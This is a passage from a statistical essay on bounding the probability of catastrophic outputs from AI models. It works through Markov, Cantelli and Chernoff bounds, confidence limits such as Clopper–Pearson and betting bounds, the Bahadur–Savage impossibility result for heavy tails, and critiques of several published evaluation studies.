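The right side is smallest when c = σ²/(a − μ), and substituting this value gives Cantelli's inequality. On the graph from the previous section, a parabola replaces the straight line above the indicator.

*Between Chebyshev and Cantelli* (Pinelis, 2010) gives the distribution that reaches the bound. It has two values, one at the threshold and the other a little below the average.

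Cantelli's bound equals the Markov bound when

σ² = μ(a − μ) = 0.02 × 999.98 ≈ 20,

and it is lower only when the variance is below that. For larger variances, Rujeerapaiboon, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables*, show that the Markov bound is still the best available for a score that can't be negative, even if the exact variance is known. The lab's own scale rules out larger variances. No score exceeds a, so X² is never more than aX, its average is at most aμ, and the variance is at most aμ − μ².

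If the variance were 1, Cantelli's bound would be

1 / (1 + 999.98²) ≈ 0.000001,

or about 1 in a million, 20 times lower than the Markov bound. The worst case would be a model that scores 1,000 about once in a million outputs and 0.019 the rest of the time. If the lab also knew that the density was decreasing, it could use an old result of Gauss's, which Huber's 2018 paper quotes, to multiply the average squared score by 4/9 before dividing by a². That would lower the bound to about 1 in 2.2 million.

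But catastrophes add about a² × p, or 1,000,000p, to the variance. The variance can be 1 only if catastrophes are no more common than about 1 in a million, so a lab that assumes a variance of 1 has more or less assumed that catastrophes are that rare.

### Powers and exponentials of the score

Markov's inequality works for other powers too:

p ≤ E[Xᵏ] / aᵏ.

The new information is the average of the score's k-th power, which gives another bound. For k = 2, *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) proves that this bound is never lower than Cantelli's, although at a variance of 1 the two differ by only 0.04%. If the lab knows the averages of X, X² and X³, it can calculate the best possible bound with a formula from Bertsimas and Popescu.

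Raising the harm scores to a higher power reduces the influence of minor harm on the bound. The model from the end of the previous section causes minor harm in 1.98% of outputs and a catastrophe once in 5 million. Its Markov bound is 1 in 50,000 with the original scores, about 1 in 4.5 million with squared scores, and almost exactly 1 in 5 million with cubed scores.

Squaring the harm scores leaves a minor harm at 1 but gives a catastrophe a score of a million. Most of the new average then comes from catastrophes, which a sample of 10,000 outputs would probably miss.

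The *Chernoff bound* uses an exponential instead of a power:

p ≤ E[e^(tX)] / e^(ta), for any t above zero.

For the same model, t = 0.01 gives a bound of about 1 in 22,000, which is looser than the Markov bound. Doubling t to 0.02 gives about 1 in 4.9 million, but catastrophes then account for about 99% of the average of e^(tX).

Exponentials are much more useful for sums of independent quantities, because the average of the product of their exponentials is the product of the averages. In the earlier example of 100 fair coin flips, the Markov bound on the chance of at least 75 heads was 67%. Cantelli's inequality lowers the bound to 3.8%, and the best Chernoff bound is about 2 in a million, fairly close to the actual chance of 3 in 10 million. But all of these figures come from knowing exactly how the coins behave, and a lab has no comparable model of how a single output gets its harm score.

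### The part of the average that comes from catastrophes

del Castillo (2023), in *Enhancing Markov and Chebyshev's Inequalities*, offers a version of Markov's inequality that seems to avoid these problems. It replaces the whole average with the part that comes from scores above the threshold. In the notation used here, with I as the indicator of a catastrophe,

p ≤ E[X × I] / a.

The proof takes one line. Since a × I is never more than X × I, the average of a × I is never more than the average of X × I. The paper describes the result as hundreds or thousands of times more accurate than Markov's original bound at high thresholds, with no new assumptions. In one example, the score follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the actual chance of exceeding 6.908 is 0.001. The new bound is 0.00114, and Markov's is 0.145.

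The theorem is correct, but it requires new information. To find the restricted average in that example, del Castillo starts from the full density, which already gives the exact probability. For the lab, the inequality is circular because every catastrophe on the lab's scale scores exactly 1,000. E[X × I] is therefore 1,000p, and the inequality reduces to p ≤ p.

Subtracting minor harm from the average could still help a lab that learned its true average from another source. Suppose it knew that the average was 0.02 and that minor harm supplied at least 0.015 of it. Catastrophes could then supply at most 0.005, and the bound on their probability would fall to 1 in 200,000. A sample with 200 minor harms is good evidence about the contribution from minor harm. But the lab in our example has only that same sample as evidence for its average, so it can't learn anything about catastrophes by subtracting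 one figure from the other.

### A limit on kurtosis

*Kurtosis* is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by σ⁴. It is 3 for a bell curve and much higher when a few extreme values supply most of the variance. In *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used an AI-guided search to find the best possible bound on the tail probability of a quantity with a known average, a known variance and a kurtosis of at most κ. They used a separate program to check the proofs' certificates in exact arithmetic.

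Write t for the threshold's distance from the average in standard deviations, (a − μ)/σ. If κ is at least t² − 1 + 1/t², knowing it adds nothing to Cantelli's inequality. If κ is smaller and t is above 1, the bound is

p ≤ (κ − 1) / ((t² − 1)² + κ − 1).

At a variance of 1, t is about 1,000, so a limit on kurtosis helps only if it is below about a million. A limit of 1,000 would lower the bound from 1 in a million to about 1 in a billion. The best bound for harm scores may be lower still, because Li and colleagues' worst case would include a score of about −0.98, which is impossible for a harm score.

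### Using the sample's own figures

Putting the variance and kurtosis of the lab's 10,000 scores into these formulas could give wrong answers, because the scores might not include a rare catastrophe. Suppose the lab's model really causes minor harm in 2% of outputs and a catastrophe in 1 in 10,000, so the true average is 0.12 instead of 0.02. The model would still get through 10,000 independent tests without a catastrophe about 37% of the time, and the results could look just like the lab's.

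| | Calculated from the lab's sample | True figure for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Variance | 0.0196 | about 100 |
| Kurtosis | 48 | about 10,000 |
| Markov bound | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 8,300 |
| Cantelli's bound | 1 in 51 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Bound from kurtosis | 1 in 55 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

With the true figures, the bounds that use more information are closer to the actual probability, and the last two match it almost exactly. The order reverses with the sample's figures, where the Markov bound is too low by a factor of 5, Cantelli's by about 5,000, and the kurtosis bound by more than 5 billion. Higher powers of the scores give more weight to extreme ones, so they magnify the error when the sample misses a catastrophe.

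## From the measured average to the true average

The Markov bound depends on the true average, which no lab can observe. The lab in the running example has only a measured average of 0.02 from 10,000 outputs. Dividing this by 1,000 gives 1 in 50,000, but Markov's inequality doesn't prove that the catastrophe probability is that low. The 10,000 scores support only a bound about 15 times weaker, which the lab can get by counting catastrophes and ignoring the average.

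### The error in using the measured average

Markov's inequality holds for the measured average, but only as a statement about the sample. If 10,000 scores average 0.02, they add up to 200, so none of them can be 1,000 or more, which the lab already knew from looking at the scores.

A claim about outputs that the lab didn't score has to allow for luck. Take the model from the end of the previous section, which causes minor harm in 2% of outputs and a catastrophe in 1 in 10,000, for a true average of 0.12. If many labs each ran 10,000 independent tests on it, their results would look roughly like this:

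| Catastrophes in the sample | Share of labs | Typical measured average | Measured average divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.02 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.12 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.22 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.32 or more | 1 in 3,100 or more |

The mean of the labs' measured averages would be 0.12, the true figure, so the estimate is unbiased. But more than a third of the labs would measure about a sixth of that, and they couldn't tell from their data that it was too low. They would claim that p is at most 1 in 50,000 when it is 1 in 10,000.

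The claim would be wrong more often for a somewhat safer model. If p were 1 in 40,000, 78% of labs would see no catastrophe, and nearly all of those labs would claim a bound that is too low.

An ordinary margin of error doesn't fix this. The usual 95% upper limit is the measured average plus 1.645 standard errors. The lab's scores have a standard deviation of 0.14, so the standard error is 0.14/√10,000 = 0.0014 and the limit is 0.0223. That gives a bound of about 1 in 45,000. The bound hardly changes because the standard deviation comes from the same sample, so it leaves out the catastrophes too. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, calculated how often the usual 95% interval contains the true average for samples of 30 scores that are each 0, ½ or 1. For the worst of 3,321 distributions, it did so only 31% of the time.

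### What a sample with no catastrophes supports

A lab can allow for luck by using an *upper confidence bound*, a number computed from a sample that lies at or above the true value in, say, 95% of samples. The simplest way to get one for p is to ask how large p could be before a clean result became very unlikely. The chance of no catastrophe in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

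p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 10,000 tests, this is 0.0002995, or about 1 in 3,340. If p were any higher, the lab would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophes.

The bound is always close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To support a bound of 1 in 50,000, the lab would need about 150,000 tests without a catastrophe.

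The *Clopper–Pearson limit* extends this to samples that do contain catastrophes. If the lab counts k catastrophes, the limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer is 5%. One catastrophe in 10,000 tests would raise the lab's limit from 3.0 to 4.7 in 10,000, and two would raise it to 6.3. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies Clopper–Pearson intervals to the probability that a language model gives a harmful output to a particular prompt.

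The bound holds for the average catastrophe probability even when some prompts are much more likely than others to lead to a catastrophe. If the probabilities for a fixed list of n prompts average p, the chance of a clean result is at most (1 − p)^n. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, show that the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit also holds for such a list when the number of catastrophes is at most n − 2, although the corresponding lower limit can fail. These results assume independent tests, and a later section covers correlated prompts.

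### Upper confidence bounds for the average

A lab can also stay with the average and do the calculation in two valid steps. First, it computes an upper confidence bound U for the true average. Then it divides U by the threshold. Whenever U is at least μ,

p ≤ μ/a ≤ U/a,

so the second step adds no further risk of error. The first step needs a *capped score*, which is a harm score with a fixed maximum. (The next section covers scores without one.) The lab's scale stops at 1,000, so it qualifies.

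The best-known method is *Hoeffding's inequality*, which Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, write for a score with any range. For 95% confidence,

U = measured average + range × √(ln 20 / 2n).

With the lab's numbers, U = 0.02 + 1,000 × 0.01224 = 12.26. Dividing by 1,000 gives a bound of 1.2%, or 1 in 82. This bound is valid but 41 times weaker than the bound from counting. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 19 million outputs to match the bound that counting gives with 10,000.

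Hoeffding's inequality gives such a wide margin because the margin depends only on the range of scores and the number of tests. It is 12.24 whether nearly every output scores 0 or half score 0 and half score 1,000. The proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of the scores, so the lab's bound uses Markov's inequality twice. Ramdas and Manole apply their random threshold to this proof and narrow a 95% interval by about 14% on average, which would still leave the lab's bound above 1%.

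*Empirical Bernstein bounds* use the spread of the sample. The version in Maurer and Pontil (2009), *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, is, for 95% confidence,

U = measured average + √(2V ln 40 / n) + 7 × range × ln 40 / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the sample. For the lab, the three terms are 0.02, 0.004 and 0.861, so U is about 0.88 and the bound on p is about 1 in 1,130. This is 14 times better than Hoeffding's. Nearly all of U comes from the last term, which still depends on the full range of the scale and so allows for catastrophes that the sample missed.

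*Betting bounds* are tighter still. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) imagine a gambler who bets against a proposed value of the average. If the gambler makes a lot of money, the proposed value is probably wrong.

Suppose the gambler bets that the true average is below m. The gambler starts with $1, and after each output with score X, the gambler's money is multiplied by

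(1,000 − X) / (1,000 − m).

If the true average is m or more, this factor averages at most 1, so the gambler expects to finish with at most $1. By Markov's inequality, the chance of finishing with $20 or more is at most 1/20. The lab can therefore reject every m for which the gambler finishes with at least $20. In the lab's sample, 9,800 outputs multiply the money by 1,000/(1,000 − m) and 200 multiply it by 999/(1,000 − m). The gambler reaches $20 when m is about 0.32, so U is 0.32 and the bound on p is about 1 in 3,130.

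The gambler in this example always makes the largest bet allowed, so one catastrophe would have wiped out all the money and left the lab with no useful bound. The lab has to fix its betting rule before it sees the scores. Practical rules bet less and adjust as the scores come in. In *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) choose the bets so that, for large independent samples, the interval is about as narrow as the ordinary one based on the normal curve. Unlike the ordinary interval, theirs is valid at any sample size, even if each score depends on earlier ones, as long as the expected score stays the same.

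Abraham recommends another method for scores with only a few possible values. It adds one imaginary output with the maximum score to the sample, gives all 10,001 outputs random weights that sum to 1, and takes the 95th percentile of the weighted average. Norbert Gaffke proposed the underlying test in 2005, but no one proved it valid until Vlassis and Thomas did in 2026. For a single scored output, the test is equivalent to Markov's inequality, according to *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026). For the lab's 10,000 outputs, the method also gives an upper bound of about 0.32.

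| Method | Upper limit for the true average | Bound on p | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured average alone | 0.02 | 1 in 50,000 | no |
| Measured average plus ordinary margin of error | 0.022 | 1 in 45,000 | no |
| Hoeffding | 12.26 | 1 in 82 | yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.88 | 1 in 1,130 | yes |
| Betting, largest bet | 0.32 | 1 in 3,130 | yes |
| Gaffke | 0.32 | 1 in 3,130 | yes |
| Counting catastrophes | not needed | 1 in 3,340 | yes |

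The best two methods for the average give 3.2 in 10,000, very close to the 3.0 from counting. The difference of 0.2 in 10,000 is the 1 in 50,000 that the lab first calculated from its minor harms. More tests wouldn't remove this difference. If the model kept causing minor harm in 2% of outputs, a bound from the average would stay at about 1 in 50,000 or higher, while a bound from counting could keep falling.

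### Why counting is never worse

No valid bound for the average can beat counting within the lab's sample, so the table's results are not just due to a failure to find a good enough bound.

To see why, suppose a model scores 1,000 with a probability just below 3.0 in 10,000 and 0 otherwise. All 10,000 of its scores would be 0 more than 5% of the time. A method with 95% confidence can't be wrong that often, so when every score is 0, its upper bound has to be at least this model's true average, just under 0.30. The lab's 200 minor harms could only push the bound up. Dividing the bound by 1,000 gives at least 3.0 in 10,000, which is the bound from counting.

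The same reasoning works for a sample with any number of catastrophes. Markov's inequality shows that the share of catastrophic outputs in the sample is at most the measured average divided by a. This compares only the two estimates, but the proof has to compare the upper bounds. The proof assumes that U never falls when a score rises and that U doesn't depend on the order of the outputs.

1. Take a sample with k catastrophes. Lower every catastrophic score to exactly a and every other score to 0. This can't raise U. The new value depends only on k, so call it U(k).

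2. Now suppose that the model really has a two-point distribution with catastrophe probability p. Its scores are already all 0 or a, so step 1 doesn't change them, and its true average is ap. Since U is valid for every distribution, U(k) is at least ap in at least 95% of samples. Hence U(k)/a is a valid upper confidence bound for p, and it never falls as k rises.

3. No such bound is ever below the Clopper–Pearson limit. Suppose one gave a lower limit, L, for some count k. Pick a value of p between L and the Clopper–Pearson limit. At this p, the chance of seeing k or fewer catastrophes is more than 5%. In all of those samples the bound would be L or lower, and so below p. It would fail more than 5% of the time, which contradicts its validity.

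4. So U/a is at least U(k)/a, which is at least the Clopper–Pearson limit.

Step 3 adapts a proof by Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*. They prove a similar result for lower limits when trials can have different probabilities, and note that the Clopper–Pearson limit is optimal when the trials are identical. Wang (2010), in *On construction of the smallest one-sided confidence interval*, credits the older result for a single probability to Bol'shev in 1965 and, independently, to Wang's own 2006 paper.

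Gaffke's method gives exactly the Clopper–Pearson limit when every score is either 0 or the maximum, and so does one of the bounds in Phan and colleagues. With any other scores, the average also includes lesser harm, and the lab can't infer anything about p from that lesser harm without knowing more about how the model's minor and catastrophic failures are related.

### When the average is still useful

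Outsiders often can't count catastrophes because a company has published only an average. If they also know the number of tests, they can apply Markov's inequality to the sample to get an upper limit on the count. An average of 0.02 over 10,000 outputs means a total harm of 200, which is too low for one catastrophe, so the Clopper–Pearson limit on the chance of a catastrophe is 3.0 in 10,000. An average of 2.5 would mean a total of 25,000 and at most 25 catastrophes. The Clopper–Pearson limit would then be about 0.35%, compared with 1.5% from Hoeffding's inequality.

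This works much less well with the yes/no harm rates that companies usually publish. A 2% harm rate over 10,000 outputs allows for up to 200 catastrophes, so the limit on p is a little over 2.2%.

The Markov bound is also useful when the upper limit on the average comes from something other than a sample. Suppose an insurer covers all the damage a chatbot causes and discloses only the total, $50 million over a billion replies. If a catastrophe means at least $10 million in damage, at most 5 of those replies were catastrophic, or 1 in 200 million. The total covers every reply, so there is no sampling error. But the bound applies only to past replies, and it fails if some damage never led to a claim.

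### How much a clean result should change the odds

A confidence limit shows which values of p are hard to reconcile with the test results. Someone deciding whether to release a model may also want to know how much a clean result should change their mind. Kaur answers this by comparing two hypotheses: the model's harm rate is at some worrying level, or it is half that level. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second. For n tests with no harm, it is

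[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n,

where p is the worrying rate. Multiplying the prior odds that the model has the worrying rate by this ratio gives the new odds.

AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean run has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which lowers the probability that the model has the worrying rate from 50% to 44%. For the lab's 10,000 tests and a worrying rate of 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 0.61 and the probability falls from 50% to 38%.

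Kaur also works out how many clean tests different standards require. "False certification" here means that a model with the worrying rate produces no harm in the whole test.

| Standard | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
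| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right standard of evidence depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, the odds that the model is unsafe have to fall by a factor of 100 to justify release. The lab's 10,000 tests are enough at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, but at 1 in 10,000 they don't halve the odds.

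Kaur takes 100,000 independent tests as the most a lab could feasibly run and concludes that clean results can't certify safety at rates of about 1 in 100,000. Kaur says labs should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such rare harms and rely on other evidence. The arithmetic is right, but the limit of 100,000 tests is an assumption. A lab with an automated grader could plausibly score a million outputs, although it would struggle to write a million unrelated prompts. Comparing the worrying rate with half that rate also makes the task harder. If the alternative were a model that never causes harm, the numbers in the three rows about odds would be about half as large.

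Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1 in 100, a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful output. Both results favor the safer hypothesis, because a model with the worrying rate would fail about five times on average. When the worrying rate is lower, one failure does count against the model, and below about 1 in 750 it is stronger evidence than a clean run. For a catastrophe with a worrying rate of 1 in 100,000, one failure would provide 266 times as much evidence as 520 clean results.

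These calculations also apply to human or automated attackers if a whole attack campaign counts as one test. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, that provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a worrying rate of 1 in 1,000. The success rate against acceptable models matters too, because if that were also 90%, a failed campaign would provide no evidence. Kaur's percentages are illustrations. A lab would have to measure both rates on reference models, and Kaur says almost no labs report doing this.

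Kaur then audited eight evaluation suites, the largest with 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of falsely certifying a model below 5% when its harm rate is 1 in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed when the rate is 1 in 1,000. A model with that lower rate would produce no harmful outputs on AdvBench 59% of the time. Comparing two models takes more data. In simulations, the suites' chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 15% to 59%, and an 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

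Kaur assumed these harm rates because few companies publish theirs, and warns that the exact percentages depend on the assumed rates. The suites also measure different things. The smallest, XSTest, mainly tests whether models refuse safe requests, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice test. The audit is therefore best read as a check on sample sizes. It is convincing on that point, because a suite of 2,100 items can't show that a harm is as rare as 1 in 10,000, whatever its items test.

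Published results often lack the numbers needed for even the simplest of these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI companies, the newest from May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. None of the nine explained how far the tests depended on one another. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were bad, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, the rate that matters to users.

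## Heavy-tailed harm

The valid bounds in the previous section all relied on the lab's scale stopping at 1,000, but harm in the world has no such limit. It may also have a *heavy tail*, which means that the probability of harm falls so slowly as its size increases that rare, extreme cases account for much of the average.

Markov's inequality holds for any harm score that is never negative, however heavy the tail, but using it requires an upper limit on the true average. If the score has no known maximum, a lab can't get a valid upper limit from a sample of any size. Some heavy-tailed scores even have an infinite average, in which case the inequality places no limit on the chance of a catastrophic output.

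### A one-in-a-million outcome

Suppose the lab removes the cap from its scale, so that graders can give any score the harm deserves. The model still causes minor harm in 2% of outputs, but one output in a million now does harm of 1 billion. That outcome adds

0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000

to the true average, which rises from 0.02 to 1,000.02. The chance that 10,000 independent tests all miss it is 0.999999^10,000, or 99%. Almost every lab that tested this model would therefore measure an average of about 0.02, which is 50,000 times too low.

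How much this matters depends on the catastrophic threshold:

| Catastrophic threshold | Actual catastrophe probability | Markov bound | Measured average divided by threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | above 1, so no information | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50 billion |

The Markov bound is correct in every row and almost exact in the last. The figures from the measured average are too low by a factor of 50 at a threshold of 1 million and 50,000 at 1 billion. At 1,000, the lab's figure happens to be high enough, but the lab couldn't know that from its sample.

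More testing helps only against outcomes that are common enough to find. By the rule of three, the lab would need about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the billion-point outcome. A trillion-point outcome with a probability of one in a billion would also add 1,000 to the average, but finding it would take about 3 billion tests.

### Why no method can fix this

A better statistical method wouldn't help. Suppose someone offers the lab a method that turns any n scores into a finite number U, and claims that U is at or above the true average in 95% of samples, whatever the model. The claim can't be true:

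1. Take any model. Since U is always finite, there is some number M, perhaps very large, that U stays below in at least 99% of this model's samples.

2. Change the model slightly. With a tiny probability ε its output does harm h, and otherwise it behaves as before. Choose ε so small that n tests miss the new outcome 99% of the time.

3. Now choose h so large that ε × h is more than M. The changed model's true average is then above M.

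4. In at least 0.99 × 0.99 = 98% of samples from the changed model, the lab sees only the old kinds of output and the method gives a U below M. The method was supposed to fail at most 5% of the time, and it fails 98% of the time.

Any percentage below 100 could replace the 99% in this argument, so the method's guaranteed success rate is zero.

This is one side of a theorem that Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. As Chen (2023) restates it in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, the theorem concerns a set of possible distributions that meets three conditions:

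- Every distribution in the set has a finite average.
- Every real number is the average of some distribution in the set.
- Any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

Under these conditions, a sample can't effectively distinguish one value of the average from another. If a method's 95% confidence intervals are valid for every distribution in the set, they must contain any given number, whether or not it is the true average, at least 95% of the time. For the lab, such an interval would nearly always contain both 0.02 and 1,000.

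Harm scores don't quite meet the second condition, because their average can't be negative. Zhu and Duchi (2026) explain in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that a known minimum makes valid *lower* limits on the average possible. For example, by Markov's inequality, the chance that a single score is at least 20 times the true average is at most 1/20, so a lab can score one output and divide by 20 to get a 95% lower limit. If the output scores 1,000, the true average is probably at least 50. A valid upper limit would need a restriction on high scores, such as a maximum. Without one, a lab can gather evidence that a model's average harm is high, but it can't show that the average is low.

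The theorem doesn't require heavy tails in any strict sense. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, point out that it applies even if the average of every power of the score is finite. The model with the billion-point outcome is an example, since its scores have a maximum and therefore a finite variance. The lab's problem is that it doesn't know the maximum.

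The *bootstrap* doesn't help either. This popular method estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the original one, but all of the lab's scores are 0 or 1, so every new sample contains only zeros and ones. Romano and Wolf show that the bootstrap's guaranteed success rate is zero even for scores with a known range, and the same is true of the ordinary margin of error. Both methods become accurate for any fixed distribution with a finite variance as the sample grows, but the sample size they need depends on the distribution, which the lab is trying to learn.

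### How much of an average rare outputs can supply

The billion-point outcome is an extreme case, but a smooth distribution can cause the same trouble. The standard example is the *Pareto distribution*. With a minimum score of 1, it is

P(X > x) = 1/x^α.

The *tail exponent*, α, controls how quickly high scores become rare. Scores above 1,000 are 100 times rarer than scores above 100 if α is 2, but only about 13 times rarer if α is 1.1. The true average is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1, so it is 11 when α is 1.1.

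Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, give a formula for how much of this average comes from the rarest outcomes. Let h be the score that outputs exceed with probability q. Scores above h follow a Pareto distribution of their own that starts at h instead of 1, so their average is h times the original average. They therefore supply a share q × h of the total. Solving 1/h^α = q gives h = q^(−1/α), so the share is

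q^((α − 1)/α).

For an exponent of 1.1 and outputs rarer than 1 in 10,000, this is 0.0001^(0.1/1.1), or 43%. The share falls quickly as the exponent rises:

| Tail exponent | Share from the top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 43% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 4.6% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

A lab that tested 10,000 outputs from a model whose harm distribution has an exponent of 1.1 would have a 37% chance of seeing none of the most harmful 1 in 10,000 outputs. If it saw none, the expected value of its measured average harm would be about 6.2, compared with a true average of 11.

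Very large samples don't fully solve the problem. Taleb and Douady simulated sampling from a distribution in which the top 1% accounts for 66% of the total. Estimates of that share averaged 49% with samples of 10,000 and only 61% with samples of 100 million.

The Markov bound holds throughout. At a threshold of 1,000, it is 11/1,000, or 1.1%, while the actual probability is 0.05%. Even the low measured average of 6.2 would give a figure above 0.05%, because most of a Pareto average comes from scores far from the threshold. So a badly underestimated average doesn't always lead to a false claim about catastrophe. The risk of a false claim is greatest when one kind of disaster accounts for most of the average, as in the two-point distribution.

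At an exponent of 1 or below, the average is infinite. When the exponent is exactly 1, scores between 1,000 and 2,000 add as much to the average as scores between 1 and 2, and so does every further doubling. If 98% of a model's outputs score 0 and the rest follow this distribution, the chance of a score of at least 1,000 is 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 50,000, the same figure the lab first calculated. But the Markov bound is infinite, and the lab wouldn't notice because the average of any sample is finite.

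### Severity tails in graded outputs

Two recent studies tried to measure the tails of language models' scores directly. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 10,000 factual questions across eight subjects and five levels of difficulty. AI judges graded each answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication, such as an invented court case). The grades measure factual error, which is related to harm but isn't the same thing.

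Wang summarizes each model's tail with a slope, b, borrowed from the study of earthquakes. For each extra point of severity, the number of errors at or above that level falls by a factor of 10^b, so a lower slope means a heavier tail. In the main example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, but their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Wang found 85 such pairs among the 210 possible pairs using scores based on human ratings, and 31 using the AI judges alone.

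Two models can have the same error rate and different tails, since such models are easy to construct on paper, but this pair is weak evidence for the idea. Wang chose a separate starting point for each model's slope. Ministral's covers only errors graded 2.5 or higher, while DeepSeek's starts much lower on the scale. Applying Wang's formula to both models from 2.5 upward, with the counts in the paper's appendix, gives slopes of 0.93 and 1.12. DeepSeek's slope then depends on about 44 errors, so the difference could easily be chance. The two models also produced major errors, graded 3 or higher, at almost the same rate, 4,261 and 4,260 per million answers.

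Other pairs in the same data differ more clearly. Gemma 3 4B and EuroLLM 9B had overall error rates of 39% and 34%, but 6.3% of Gemma's answers had major errors, compared with 1.8% of EuroLLM's. Wang compared the rates of major errors in all pairs with similar overall error rates and found 58 significant differences after correcting for multiple comparisons. However, the second judge often failed on answers from smaller models, so comparisons involving those models are less certain.

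Wang also tested whether mild errors on easy questions can predict serious errors on hard ones. Following a plan fixed in advance, Wang fitted each model's slope on the two easiest levels and used it to predict the number of major errors on the two hardest. The prediction had to be within a factor of 1.5 of the real count for at least 65% of the models. It was for 4 of the 21, and it was too low for the other 17. The slopes on easy and hard questions were about the same on average (0.92 and 0.96), but hard questions led to more errors at every level of severity. A lab that tested with mild prompts and extrapolated to harsh ones could likewise underestimate the risk.

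Two of Wang's three planned robustness checks failed. In one, Wang merged the nine grades into seven or five and compared the resulting ranking of models by slope with the original ranking. The correlation needed to be above 0.85, but it was 0.43 with seven grades and 0.16 with five. The other failed check adjusted for judges who grade too harshly, which was a concern because a human reviewer thought that a third of the answers graded 2 deserved 0 or 0.5. That correlation was 0.847, just below the required 0.85. The third check passed narrowly, with estimates from random halves of the data typically varying by about 14%, against a limit of 15%. The slope is still hard to rely on as a measure of tail shape because it depends so much on the number of grades.

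Zhou (2026) reached a more skeptical conclusion in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*. Zhou had four open models complete passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that often draw out offensive text, and scored the completions with Detoxify, a program that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. Zhou then estimated each model's *tail index*, which for a heavy tail is 1 divided by the tail exponent. An index of 0 means the tail falls exponentially, and a negative index means it has an upper limit.

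In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's input seemed to make its tail much heavier, raising the estimated index from 0.69 to 0.97. The fitted distribution passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, but each estimate used only the 100 highest scores. With 30,000 prompts per condition, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so the difference in the pilot was due to sampling error.

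The four models still seemed to have very heavy tails, with indices from 0.9 to 1.2. These correspond to exponents from about 1.1 to 0.8, which imply averages that are barely finite or infinite. An infinite average is impossible here because a toxicity probability can't exceed 1. Zhou converted each probability s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, and refitted the top 1% of scores. The indices fell to between −0.18 and 0, and the fits passed the test for all four models.

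Zhou concludes that the true tails are light, which is too strong if it is meant to cover harm as well as scores. For small probabilities, the new scale is nearly a plain logarithm, and the logarithm of a Pareto variable always has an exponential tail, with an index of 0. The conversion would therefore make a heavy tail look light. The result is good evidence that the tail index of these scores depends on the scale.

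To guard against such false findings, Zhou proposes a protocol for anyone who claims that two models differ in tail shape:

- The models have to match in their average and in the average of their worst tenth of outputs.
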